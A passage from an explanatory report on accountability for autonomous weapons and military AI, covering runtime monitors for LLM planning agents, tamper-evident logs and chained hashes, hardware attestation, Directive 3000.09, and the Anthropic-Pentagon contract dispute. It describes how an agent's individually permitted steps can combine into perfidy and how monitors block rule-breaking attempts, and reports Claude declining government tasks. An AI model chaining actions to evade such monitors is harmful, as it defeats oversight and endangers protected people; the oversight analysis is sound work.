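Much of the work from 2026 applies the same idea to large language models in military planning. These systems propose actions by calling other software, so a monitor can check the actions at that point. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, argue that checking each action separately is not enough. In one of their examples, a model helps plan medical evacuations. It requests protective medical markings for a flight, plans a route across the front line, and adds ammunition to the cargo list. Each step is admissible on its own, but together they would put ammunition on an aircraft marked as protected from attack.

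Their monitor combines checks on place, timing and text, and tests each action on a copy of the simulated world before allowing it. In the simulations, it blocked every attempt to make the system break its rules and had no observed false alarms, while versions with only one or two kinds of check let many attempts through. The monitor can also return an uncertain verdict. Perfidy is the war crime of abusing protected status to attack an enemy. Whether the flight would qualify depends partly on intent, which they concede "a monitor cannot establish", so the monitor blocks the flight based on the observable facts. None of this work puts a language model between a sensor and a weapon.

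*Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) also applies written constraints to the use of force, listing ten rules of engagement for a simulated checkpoint. Unlike Arkin's design, it does not let operators override the rules, and it responds to unclear intent with defensive monitoring. Its first rule forbids lethal force "unless hostile intent is confirmed by sensor evidence", but no sensor measures intent, so the rule has the same weakness as the munition's third check.

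Even simple rules need careful testing. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an imaginary agent called Fluffy, which may use a taser under certain conditions and must stay within 200 metres of home. The rules gave the right answer in all five scenarios, but some of the original tests were wrong and reported failures. That mistake was harmless, but a faulty test that passed a faulty rule would be much harder to notice.

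For systems whose outputs vary from run to run, *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes contracts that a system has to satisfy only with a stated probability. A probability of 99.9% sounds reassuring, but over 1,000 independent decisions the chance of at least one violation is:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

This may be acceptable for drafting evacuation plans, where a monitor or a person can catch the error. For a weapon, the army would also need to know which violations to expect, because a late report and an attack on a hospital would each count as one violation.

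A more ambitious proposal, *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), would turn rules of engagement and the commander's intent into executable clauses, enforced partly in hardware. It claims this would apply the commander's judgement to each engagement before the system acts, though it leaves lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper. In the harvester case, the driver would have died even if hardware had perfectly enforced the commander's area and deadline.

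## Recorders and audit trails for autonomous machines

When a runtime monitor lets a wrong attack through, investigators need a record of what the machine detected and how it responded. Aviation has the longest experience with such records. Larger aircraft began to carry flight data recorders in 1958 (Winfield, van Maris et al., 2022, *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*). The first recorders stored little more than navigation data and the movements of the controls, while modern ones store over 1,000 parameters, including the autopilot's settings.

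Recorders keep only the latest data and overwrite the rest. A flight recorder typically holds 17 to 25 hours and a car's recorder as little as 30 seconds, according to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020). If the munition in the harvester case had carried a 30-second recorder, the data would have covered its dive but not the hour of searching before it.

### The ethical black box

The roboticist Alan Winfield and the Oxford computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed a flight recorder for robots in *The case for an ethical black box* (2017). The recorder would continuously store sensor data and the robot's internal status, so that investigators could find out how and why a robot caused an accident. They called it "ethical" because they thought it irresponsible to deploy a robot without one.

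*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) extended the idea to robots with an ethical governor like Arkin's. The recorder would store the governor's internal states in sequence, so an investigator could see which checks an attack had passed. The paper left open what else to record, how often and for how long.

The 2022 draft standard addresses some of these questions for social robots, which are designed to interact with people. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect the robot's behaviour. Each record includes the time from both the recorder's clock and the robot's. Records have fields for sensor readings, motor positions, typed or spoken commands, the state of the wireless link, and the robot's decisions. The recorder must also hold the name and contact details of a responsible person, which is a small step towards traceability to a person.

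Most of the useful fields are optional, however. A robot could comply without recording any sensor readings, commands or decisions. The draft's sample log also contains a mistake. A command to run has the time 08:40:27 but appears between records from 08:40:38 and 08:40:40. This is probably a copying error, since an earlier command to halt has the same time. In a real inquiry, a mistake like this could make it impossible to tell whether an operator's order came before or after an attack.

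### IEEE 7001

The IEEE, a professional body for engineers, publishes a more general standard on the transparency of autonomous systems. IEEE (2022) lists it as active, with approval in December 2021 and publication the following March. It sets levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for each of five groups, including users, safety certifiers and accident investigators. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe the levels for investigators in the draft, each of which includes the ones before it:

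1. The robot has a device that can capture and play back the situation around it before and during an accident.
2. It logs sensor inputs, user commands and motor outputs, with dates and times.
3. The log follows an open or industry standard and includes high-level decisions.
4. The log includes the reasons for those decisions.
5. The designers give investigators tools to visualise the log.

The step from level 3 to level 4 is the hardest, because the recorder needs access to the internal workings of the control software. Recorders in driverless cars have fallen short at this step. Investigators could use them to see what went wrong but not why, according to IEEE SA's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*.

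The word "compliant" should not reassure a buyer. Under the draft, a system complies if it reaches level 1 for just one of the five groups, and a manual is enough to reach level 1 for users. A munition with a manual and no recorder would therefore comply. Winfield and colleagues themselves call a bare claim of compliance misleading, and want makers to state the level for each group.

### A staged accident

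Recorders for robots have had few realistic trials. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes an accident staged with volunteer actors at a Bristol laboratory in February 2024. "Paul" wore a powered exoskeleton to lift boxes in a warehouse. He scuffled with a colleague, "Mike", who fell and accused Paul of using the machine's strength to push him. Paul later went back to work alone, and a box fell on his face. Two volunteer investigators who had not seen these events then inspected the scene, interviewed everyone and read the log.

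The recorder stored twelve values once a second on a separate laptop. In the second accident, every value dropped to zero when Paul fell, so the investigators concluded that the exoskeleton had lost power. The organisers had indeed planned a power cut. In a real accident, though, a recorder fault might also produce a row of zeros, so a separate entry for power would help distinguish the two.

The first accident remained unresolved. The log showed no arm movement during the scuffle, which suggested that Paul had not pushed Mike. But the investigators could not be confident because an unplanned fault that day had kept the muscle-sensor readings out of the log. Even in a laboratory, with staff watching the equipment, the recorder failed to capture the most direct evidence of what a person had tried to do.

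### What a weapon's log would need

A weapon's log needs to record more than a warehouse robot's, because investigators also have to find out whether anyone could have stopped the attack. The table uses the harvester case with the monitor from the previous section.

| Entry | Question it answers | In the harvester case |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | What was in front of the weapon? | Images of a long vehicle with a pipe on top |
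| Software and model version | Which program made the decision, and which other weapons use it? | Whether to recall the army's other munitions |
| Settings | What did people tell it to do? | The target profile, the rectangle and the ninety minutes |
| Confidence scores | How well did the object match the profile? | 0.94, against a threshold of 0.90 |
| Rejected targets | What did it decide not to attack? | Perhaps other harvesters that scored just under 0.90 |
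| Human commands | Who ordered, changed or tried to stop the attack? | A launch order at 2:00 p.m. and no abort command |
| Link status | Could anyone have intervened? | No, because of jamming |
| Synchronised time | In what order did things happen? | Whether the harvester arrived before or after the launch |

Logs need to include rejected targets, which designers could easily leave out because nothing happened to them. If the munition had rejected four other harvesters with scores between 0.86 and 0.89, investigators would know at once that its attack on the fifth was not an isolated error. A log of attacks alone would show only a single confident match.

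When a person approves each target, the log should also preserve what that person saw. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a log for AI agents, programs that carry out long series of actions on computers. Its approval entry includes the approver's identity, the exact prompt on the screen and the time. The paper also recommends a cryptographic signature that ties the approver to that action. If a targeting system also recorded when each proposal appeared, investigators could see how long an officer took to approve it. An approval after two seconds, rather than a minute, would be useful evidence of automation bias.

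None of these entries covers the decisions made before the commander received the weapon. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* suggests storing approvals and waivers in the same record as the software versions they apply to, instead of leaving them in email threads. For the munition, such a record might name the official who accepted tests done only in a desert. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes registering each state of a military system's model and linking the weapon's legal review to that state, which would reveal any software update made after the review. The paper illustrates its signed mission plans with a fictional rescue drone, and its proposal has not been tried on a weapon.

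### How chained hashes reveal tampering

The army that launched the munition may also hold its log, so outsiders need a way to check that nobody has altered the log. The usual method uses a hash function, which turns any piece of data into a short number called a hash. If each entry's hash also depends on the hash before it, changing one entry changes all the later hashes.

A toy version is simple enough to check by hand. Multiply the entry's value by 7, add 3 times the previous hash, and keep the last two digits. Suppose that, in another version of the case, the operator lowered the threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 before launch, and the harvester scored 0.84:

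| Entry | Value | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Threshold, in hundredths | 80 | 7 × 80 + 3 × 0 = 560 | 60 |
| 2. Score, in hundredths | 84 | 7 × 84 + 3 × 60 = 768 | 68 |
| 3. Seconds to impact when the dive starts | 10 | 7 × 10 + 3 × 68 = 274 | 74 |

After the attack, the operator changes the first value to 90 to make it look as if the software had ignored its threshold. The first hash should now be 30, so the stored hash of 60 reveals the change. A more careful forger would recalculate the whole chain as 30, 78, 04. Anyone who had written down the original final hash, 74, would still notice the mismatch. If nobody outside the army had a copy of that hash, the forged chain would look genuine.

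With only two digits, a forger could soon find different entries that also end in 74. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, whose hashes are so long that nobody knows a practical way to find such a match. The draft standard for the ethical black box instead uses a non-cryptographic checksum, which can reveal accidental damage, but someone who alters a record can compute a new checksum for it.

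Bindschaedler and colleagues keep the operator from changing the final hash by grouping entries into batches and publishing a 32-byte hash for each batch on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain. In their tests, the system detected every edited, deleted or reordered entry, and every attempt to show different histories to different people, with no false alarms. It added about 48 millionths of a second per event, and publication cost $2.30 per 100,000 events. Parties that already trust the same auditor can use a simpler system, but two countries at war probably have no such auditor.

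A munition with a jammed link cannot publish anything in flight. The army could deposit a hash of the software and settings before launch, so that nobody could later change them without detection. Whoever recovered the chip first could still forge the entries from 2:00 to 3:04 p.m., unless the hardware protected them.

Even a perfect chain does not prove that an entry was true when the system wrote it. If the classifier mislabelled the harvester as a gun, the chain would preserve that error. Once an intruder controls the machine, new entries may also be false. The chain does not prove that the log is complete either. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their aims, because the recorder can protect only the events that reach it.

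### Proving which software was running

A signature on a log shows which key signed it, but the same software may have produced both the log and the actions it records. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) compares such a log to a logbook kept by the crew. People trust a flight recorder, by contrast, because its manufacturer seals it and an independent investigator opens it.

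Sokolov proposes a security chip that measures the software as it loads, including the AI model, and signs the measurement together with a hash of the recorded outcome. An independent checker compares the measurement with the approved version. In a small experiment, the checker accepted the approved version, flagged a change simulating a swapped model, and rejected an old measurement and a forged outcome. The chip was emulated in software, so the experiment demonstrated the procedure but not the security of real hardware.

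For a weapon, this could settle whether the munition carried the version the lawyers had reviewed. Sokolov acknowledges that somebody still has to trust the chip's maker and the checker. A foreign investigator may trust neither if both belong to the state under investigation.

### What replay can and cannot explain

Investigators can rerun the software if they have the right version, settings and inputs. In the version of the first section's harvester case where the memory chip was intact, the laboratory copy of the software made the same mistake as the munition.

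This is harder than it sounds. Some models include random choices, so the log must store the state of the random number generator. Sokolov also points out that computers can get different results when they add the same numbers in a different order, because they round after each step. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits:

(1000 + 4) + 4 = 1000, but 1000 + (4 + 4) = 1010

Because computers round as they add, the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Graphics processors may add millions of numbers in an order that depends on the hardware, so a network's score of 0.9001 on the munition could become 0.8999 in the laboratory, on the other side of the threshold. Compressed images may also change the score, since the network originally processed uncompressed ones. The recorder in the ethical black box draft stores JPEG images, perhaps one every ten seconds, which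 would help a human investigator but might not be enough to reproduce a score.

Replay is more informative when investigators change the inputs. They can erase the harvester's unloading pipe from the image and see whether the score falls, or run the software on a hundred other harvesters. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes explanations that others can test in this way from those that only make an outcome sound reasonable.

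If the score falls from 0.94 to 0.30 without the pipe, the pipe was a cause of the attack, though not anyone's reason for attacking. The commander attacked to silence the enemy's artillery, and the testers presumably had reasons for choosing a desert. Investigators have to look for these reasons in orders, test plans and interviews.

### The limits of explaining a neural network

Researchers have developed several methods to show which parts of an input affected a neural network's output. LIME varies the input slightly and fits a simpler model to the results. SHAP uses a method from game theory for dividing a payout fairly among players. Some networks compute attention weights as they run, which indicate the parts of the input they used most.

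SHAP's principle works as follows. Suppose the classifier gives a score of 0.10 when investigators hide both the pipe and the long body, 0.40 with only the pipe visible, 0.30 with only the body, and 0.94 with both. The pipe adds 0.30 if it appears first and 0.64 if it appears second, and its share is the average:

(0.30 + 0.64) / 2 = 0.47

The body's share is 0.37, and the two shares together account for the rise from 0.10 to 0.94. Investigators can learn from this what the software responded to. But a real self-propelled gun also has a long body with a tube on top and could produce the same two numbers, so they can't tell from the explanation whether the classification was right.

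These methods also explain one output at a time, while an attack results from a sequence of decisions. Attention weights, in addition, often fail to reflect what caused the output. Plausible explanations can also do harm. Winfield and colleagues, in their paper on the IEEE standard, cite a study in which explanations made people overconfident in a model. A log should therefore keep measurements separate from software-generated explanations. Bindschaedler and colleagues log only the action a model proposed and leave out its written reasoning, partly because the reasoning varies between versions.

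### TRACE: recording decisions as the robot makes them

Temel (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots*, proposes building the record into the robot's decision-making instead of explaining the network afterwards. The framework, TRACE, has four layers:

1. *Semantic perception* lists the objects around the robot, with the sensor data behind each one.
2. *Belief reasoning* estimates what the robot cannot observe directly, such as whether an aisle is blocked, and links each estimate to its evidence.
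3. *Action synthesis* chooses an action and records the alternatives, the reason for the choice and what would have changed it.
4. *Execution verification* compares the action with its result and writes a timestamped record.

In one example, a simulated warehouse robot stopped because it had detected a worker 1.5 metres away. Its log also recorded that it would have slowed down instead if the worker had been at least 2 metres away. This kind of entry would meet level 4 of the IEEE scale.

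Temel tested TRACE in 500 simulated decision cycles, 100 in each of five scenarios, but not on a physical robot. The paper reports that 98.6% of the factors behind decisions could be traced to sensor data and that the log covered 99.0% of the time. It counts 98.1% of decisions as reconstructable, meaning that the log contained the action, the alternatives and the reason. Recording took about 0.12 milliseconds per cycle.

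The last percentage is doubtful. The paper also states that 23 of the 500 decisions could not be fully reconstructed, which would make the rate 95.4%. That is close to what the simulation's settings predict. Temel programmed it to cut off the reason in 2% of cycles and to run out of time for the alternatives' conditions in 2.5%, so if these faults were independent, the expected rate would be:

0.98 × 0.975 ≈ 95.6%

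The test therefore shows that the software runs and produces the intended records, but it gives little evidence of how often a real robot's log would fail. The comparison with LIME, SHAP and attention is weaker still, because Temel estimated those methods' scores from how they work instead of running them.

In the harvester case, TRACE might have logged "self-propelled gun, score 0.94; would resume search if score below 0.90". Every factor would lead back to a camera image, so the attack would count as fully traceable. The log would help investigators quickly rule out a navigation fault and concentrate on the classifier, but it would not show how the neural network classified the image as a gun.

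### What is in service and what is only proposed

Many of the simpler parts of such a log already exist. *Runtime Anomaly Detection for Drones* (Tan et al., 2025) reports that most drones, especially industrial ones, log their flight status, sensor readings, motor outputs and settings. In June 2023, the IEEE ratified a newer recorder standard for automated cars that includes a lock on the data connector to prevent tampering, according to IEEE Spectrum.

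| Method | Status |
|---|---|
| Flight data recorders | Standard in aircraft |
| Car event data recorders | In wide use |
| Drone flight logs | On most drones |
| Combat-system recordings | In use on the USS Vincennes by 1988 |
| IEEE 7001 | Published standard, with levels that depend on the system and its risks |
| Chained hashes | In use for cloud computing logs; a prototype for AI agents |
| Ethical black box | Draft standard and staged trials |
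| Hardware proof of the model version | Tested on an emulated chip |
| TRACE | Tested in simulation |

None of these works describes a munition in service that records its scores and rejected targets. Armies may have such munitions but not disclose them.

### When the weapon destroys its own recorder

A loitering munition's recorder would have to survive a warhead exploding right beside it, whereas an airliner's has to survive a crash. Armour thick enough for that would use weight that the designers want for fuel or explosives. The alternative is to transmit the data before impact, which requires a working communications link.

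Suppose the munition's camera takes ten greyscale images a second, each with a million pixels at one byte per pixel. Add ten decision records a second at 5 kilobytes each, the upper end of Temel's estimate for TRACE, and assume a link that carries 100 kilobits per second. The flight lasts 64 minutes:

| Data | Rate | Total | Share the link could carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 80,000 kilobits per second | 38.4 gigabytes | 1/800 |
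| Decision records | 400 kilobits per second | 192 megabytes | 1/4 |

An ordinary memory card could hold all of it, but the link could not carry even the decision records in full. The munition could instead send a small package when it chooses a target. An uncompressed 200-by-200-pixel square around the target takes 40 kilobytes, and one decision record brings the total to 45 kilobytes, or 360 kilobits. The package might be enough to replay the classification, and sending it takes 3.6 seconds, well within a ten-second dive. If jamming cuts the link to 10 kilobits per second, sending it takes 36 seconds, and the munition would have to wait before diving.

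In the harvester case the jamming was complete, so no transmission would have got through. The munition could drop a small recorder before the dive, but the army would have to find it behind the enemy's front line. Transmitting can also reveal the munition's position to the enemy.

### Capture and secrecy

The enemy may recover a munition's recorder before its owner does. If the log is readable, the enemy could learn which shapes the munition attacks and which it ignores, and disguise its own guns accordingly. Encryption can prevent this if the munition carries only the key that encrypts the log, while the key that decrypts it stays at headquarters. However, the key that signs the log has to be on board, and an enemy who extracted it could forge convincing logs of attacks that never happened.

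Encryption also gives the army control over what investigators can read. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event with its own key, so an operator can disclose three entries out of a thousand without exposing the others. An army could use this to reveal the settings and the final score while protecting the rest of the flight, but it could also disclose only the three entries that suit it. The sequence numbers would show outsiders that the other 997 exist, and a hash published earlier would prevent the army from rewriting them, but neither would force it to hand over the keys.

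According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), civilian investigators without full access to an AI system often depend on its provider's voluntary cooperation for lasting evidence. A duty to keep logs, one of the proposals for the UN text, would not by itself end that dependence.

### Swarms with many separate logs

When several munitions share information, no single log contains the whole decision. Suppose munition A identifies an object as a "gun" and passes the object's position to munition B, which attacks. A's clock is two seconds fast. A logs sending the message at 3:03:42 and B logs receiving it at 3:03:41, so B seems to have received the message before A sent it.

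Chained hashes can establish the order of log entries more reliably than better clocks would. In the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, when agent A delegates a task to agent B, B's log includes the hash of A's request, so A's entry must have come first, whatever the clocks showed.

That still leaves the problem of recovering the logs. If three munitions contributed to an attack and investigators have an independent 60% chance of finding each log, their chance of finding all three is:

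0.6³ ≈ 22%

Each munition could store copies of the others' key log entries. This would make the records more likely to survive, but it would use more of the scarce bandwidth and leave more data for the enemy to recover from each wreck.

*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), which examines teams of people and drone swarms in crisis management, asks whether a swarm's log is meant for debugging, training, incident review or evidence. The purpose affects what engineers keep. If the log is for debugging, they might save only the cycles in which the software reported an error, and a harvester that scored 0.94 would not have triggered an error.

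## The Pentagon's rules: Directive 3000.09 and the principle of traceable AI

The US military's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in November 2012. The latest published version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original, describes it in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* as the first major update since 2012. The directive sets conditions for designing and using autonomous weapons but does not ban them. Some of these weapons need approval from senior officials.

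### Which weapons need senior approval

The directive defines an autonomous weapon much as SIPRI does. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. The munition in the harvester case searched for self-propelled artillery in general, so it was autonomous.

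Autonomous weapons need two senior approvals, one before formal development and one before fielding. Four kinds of weapon are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, by engaging objects in a sudden or massed attack;
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels by engaging objects;
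- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects.

The second exemption would probably cover a Patriot battery that defends itself automatically under its crew's supervision. The crew that shot down the Tornado also thought they were defending their battery, so some exempt weapons can still cause fatal mistakes. The directive does not cover mines or cyber weapons at all.

### Duties of design and duties of use

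The directive's best-known phrase requires that weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A human doesn't have to approve each attack, because a commander may exercise her judgment hours earlier, when she chooses the area and the time limit.

Other duties apply to the people who use the weapon. The table separates the two and applies them to the harvester case:

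| Duty | Type | In the harvester case |
|---|---|---|
| Test the weapon realistically, against an enemy who adapts | Design | The testers worked only in a desert |
| Make it complete attacks within the intended time and area | Design | It did |
| Give operators an understandable interface, feedback on the system's status, and clear steps for switching functions on and off | Design | Useless after launch, because of jamming |
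| Train operators and commanders in the system's limits | Preparation for use | The commander had heard one sentence in a briefing |
| Take appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement | Use | Arguable |
| Use the weapon consistently with its design, testing and training | Use | Doubtful, since nobody had tested it over farmland |

The last duty would probably help an investigator most, because it connects how a weapon is used to what its testers tried. It falls on the combatant commanders, who head large commands such as US Central Command.

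It's less clear that moving the munition from desert to farmland would require a new senior review. The directive requires one for a modified weapon whose intended environment differs substantially from the approved one, but here the army moved the munition without modifying it. Reviewers do have to verify, before fielding, that someone is monitoring for changes in the environment that could cause failures. A good monitoring team would have flagged the harvest by July.

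### When limits or links fail

If a weapon can't complete an attack within the commander's limits, it must end the attack or get more input from an operator before continuing. A jammed munition in that position must end the attack because it can't get the input. Losing the link doesn't trigger the rule by itself, so the rule would have let the munition dive at 3:04 p.m., when it was inside its rectangle with twenty-six minutes left.

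Under the 2012 version, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform that lost its communications link could not choose targets that no operator had selected. The 2023 version has no such rule and mentions degraded communications only in its list of possible causes of failure. This may have changed little in practice, because a drone designed to choose its own targets when it loses its link has an autonomous mode. It therefore loses the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons and normally needs senior approval.

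The directive also sets out in general terms how far safety takes priority over the mission. Minimizing failures means reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not taking the lowest possible risk by never attacking. This is a reasonable position for a military, but the directive gives no figure for "acceptable". One under secretary must oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, so figures may exist elsewhere. By contrast, anyone with enough mines can test the treaty limit on mines of one in 1,000 after 120 days.

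Even if there were a numerical threshold, the test conditions would matter as much as the number, as they did for the mines in Kuwait. Three hundred attacks without an error in a desert would suggest an error rate below 1% there, but would not show how often the weapon would mistake a harvester for a target.

### What "traceable" covers

In February 2020 the secretary of defense adopted the principles that military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The 2023 directive applies them to weapons. "Traceable" means that relevant personnel have an appropriate understanding of the technology, how it was developed and how it operates, including through "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedures and documentation".

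Nearly everything in this definition exists before the weapon is launched. "Operational methods", the original wording for how AI operates, could cover how units use a weapon in general, but the definition does not mention individual attacks, targets, commands or logs. If the munition had no recorder but its makers kept every training picture and test report and explained them to the right people, they could plausibly claim to have met the principle. Investigators could then learn how the classifier was trained to recognize guns, but not what it detected in the field.

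The definition goes further than ordinary technical traceability in requiring people to understand the system, which is half of the tracing condition. The other half, awareness of one's own responsibility, is closer to the "responsible" principle, under which personnel remain responsible for how they develop and use AI. But no provision requires the same person to have both the understanding and the awareness, so a programmer could satisfy one principle and a commander the other.

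The directive comes closest to requiring logs in its provisions on testing. The Pentagon's director of operational testing sets standards for collecting data from fielded weapons, partly so that testers can check whether later changes have weakened safety features. This data might help an inquiry, but the directive does not require a record of each attack or specify how long anyone must keep one.

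The Pentagon uses the word "traceability" in much the same way in newer rules on software. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, an instruction that took effect in September 2026 requires teams that write or test software with AI to keep a record, for traceability, of the models, versions and significant datasets they used.

### NATO and the United Kingdom

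NATO adopted six principles for military AI in 2021, one of which combines explainability with traceability. Under this principle, AI applications should be understandable and transparent, with the help of review methods, sources and procedures, and NATO or its members should verify and validate them. This is close to the American definition and has the same gap, since explainability might extend to a single classification but this is not explicit. A different principle requires clear human responsibility.

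Britain's main rulebook is JSP 936, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It puts into practice five principles from 2022. The closest to traceability is "understanding", which applies to both systems and their outputs. "Responsibility" requires accountability for outcomes and defined means of human control throughout a system's life.

These words are easier to apply to a single attack, where a score of 0.94 for a harvester is an output and the driver's death is an outcome. Defence organisations must also appoint senior officers responsible for AI, which gives an inquiry somebody to question. But such an officer may be as far from the launch as the American reviewers are.

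### The munition goes through review

Suppose the United States developed the munition from the harvester case. Staff determine that it is autonomous and that no exemption applies. Before formal development, three officials review it: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They verify, among other things, that the design allows for human judgement, that it accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. The proposal describes attacks on artillery in open desert, and the officials approve it.

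Testers then take the munition to the desert. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering as one of the three approving officials, who now need evidence instead of plans. Tests must have assessed the munition under realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it doesn't work as intended. The lawyers complete their review. Someone added "and similar open terrain" to a draft, so the final approval covers that terrain as well as desert.

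A year later, a software update extends the munition's detection range. A programme official decides that the change is not substantial, so senior officials do not review the munition again. The commander receives it in August.

After the attack, an investigator would want these documents:

| Document | Whom it leads to | What it might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The two senior approvals, with their drafts | Four senior officials and their staff | Who added "and similar open terrain", and why |
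| Test plans and reports | The testers | That no trial included farm machinery |
| Legal reviews | The lawyers | What they knew about likely errors |
| The decision on the update | The programme official | Whether the approval covered the version that hit the harvester |
| Training records | The commander and the operator | What they had learned about the munition's limits |
| The mission order and launch record | The commander and the operator | Who chose the target profile, the rectangle and the ninety minutes |
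| The munition's log | No person by itself | Which version ran, with which settings, and what it detected |

The directive requires the training and the activities behind the first three rows. It would therefore help with a problem in the Patriot case, where the published findings did not name the people who approved the criteria for identifying missiles. For weapons exempt from senior review, it provides for a document recording why the review was unnecessary.

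The directive does not specify the mission order or the munition's log, so these depend on other military rules, habit and the engineers. Without these documents, which connect the munition to this particular attack, investigators could trace the weapon to four senior officials but could not trace the attack to anyone.

In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review if one of the reviewers requests it. The directive sets no time limit for a waiver. A waiver does not cancel the separate duties to test the weapon and review its legality. The request would also be a valuable record, because it would show who considered the need urgent.

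### The position in December 2026

President Trump ordered an update of the directive in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The memorandum gave the secretary of war (the administration's new title for the defense secretary) 90 days to complete the update and required annual reviews after that. Trump signed it on 5 June, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, so the deadline was 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December.

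A revision of the directive could exist without being public. In April the Pentagon approved a new doctrine on choosing targets without announcing it. Bloomberg reported its contents two months later in an article that NDTV republished as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine foresees systems in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor them, and suggests that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The practice the official described is stricter than the 2023 directive requires, so officials could abandon it without changing the directive.

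There is no public evidence of a waiver either, but that proves little, because the Pentagon has declined to discuss individual weapons.

The defence act for fiscal year 2024 requires the secretary to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive. The act for fiscal year 2025 also requires annual reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Committee members could therefore learn about a secret revision, but not a foreign investigator or a victim's family.

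The Pentagon is trying to field autonomous weapons faster. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered preparations for an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on further guidance in December. A Senate committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would create a similar command with authority over its own operational testing. Support in Congress looked uncertain in December, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. If the provision became law, the organisation that wanted a weapon would also help decide whether its tests were realistic enough, and it might be less inclined to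 look for difficult cases such as a harvester.

Another memo from September concerns counter-drone weapons, some of which would qualify for the directive's exemptions. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, lawyers should review such a weapon within ten days of receiving the necessary information, and officials who reject a request must sign an explanation. The signed explanation makes refusals easier to trace, but an inquiry into a mistaken attack would need an equally good explanation of why somebody approved the weapon.

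### Anthropic and the limits of a contract

A company that supplies AI to the military can try to set stricter limits than the directive does. Anthropic's contract terms prohibited using its Claude language models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a report on the small site Bot Mutiny that quotes the court's opinion. In January 2026 Hegseth told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. This conflicted with Anthropic's terms because autonomous weapons are not illegal as such in the United States. Anthropic refused the new term in February, and on 3 March Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk.

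Anthropic argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, according to the Reuters report *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic* in The Straits Times. Hegseth argued that an overly constrained model might shut down during an operation. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington sided with him 2–1.

The majority's reasoning matters for fail-safe design because it treats a model's refusal as a possible failure. Anthropic had trained some of its restrictions into Claude, which had declined tasks from government users. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. A refusal would have saved the harvester's driver, but it could kill a crew with a real missile coming towards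 them. The court did not decide which danger is greater. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the court asked only whether the secretary's judgement was reasonable.

The dispute exposed weaknesses in contract limits. They last only as long as the customer accepts them, and the Pentagon could find other suppliers. Their wording can also be unclear in practice. Anthropic and the Pentagon had already disagreed about whether the terms barred using Claude in an overseas operation. To enforce such a term, a supplier also needs either a record of what the customer did or a technical means of preventing prohibited use.

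The June memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that US forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. It also directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly violate its policies. The military could still install its own version of Arkin's governor, but the people who could switch it off would then belong to the military, whose attacks it was supposed to restrain.

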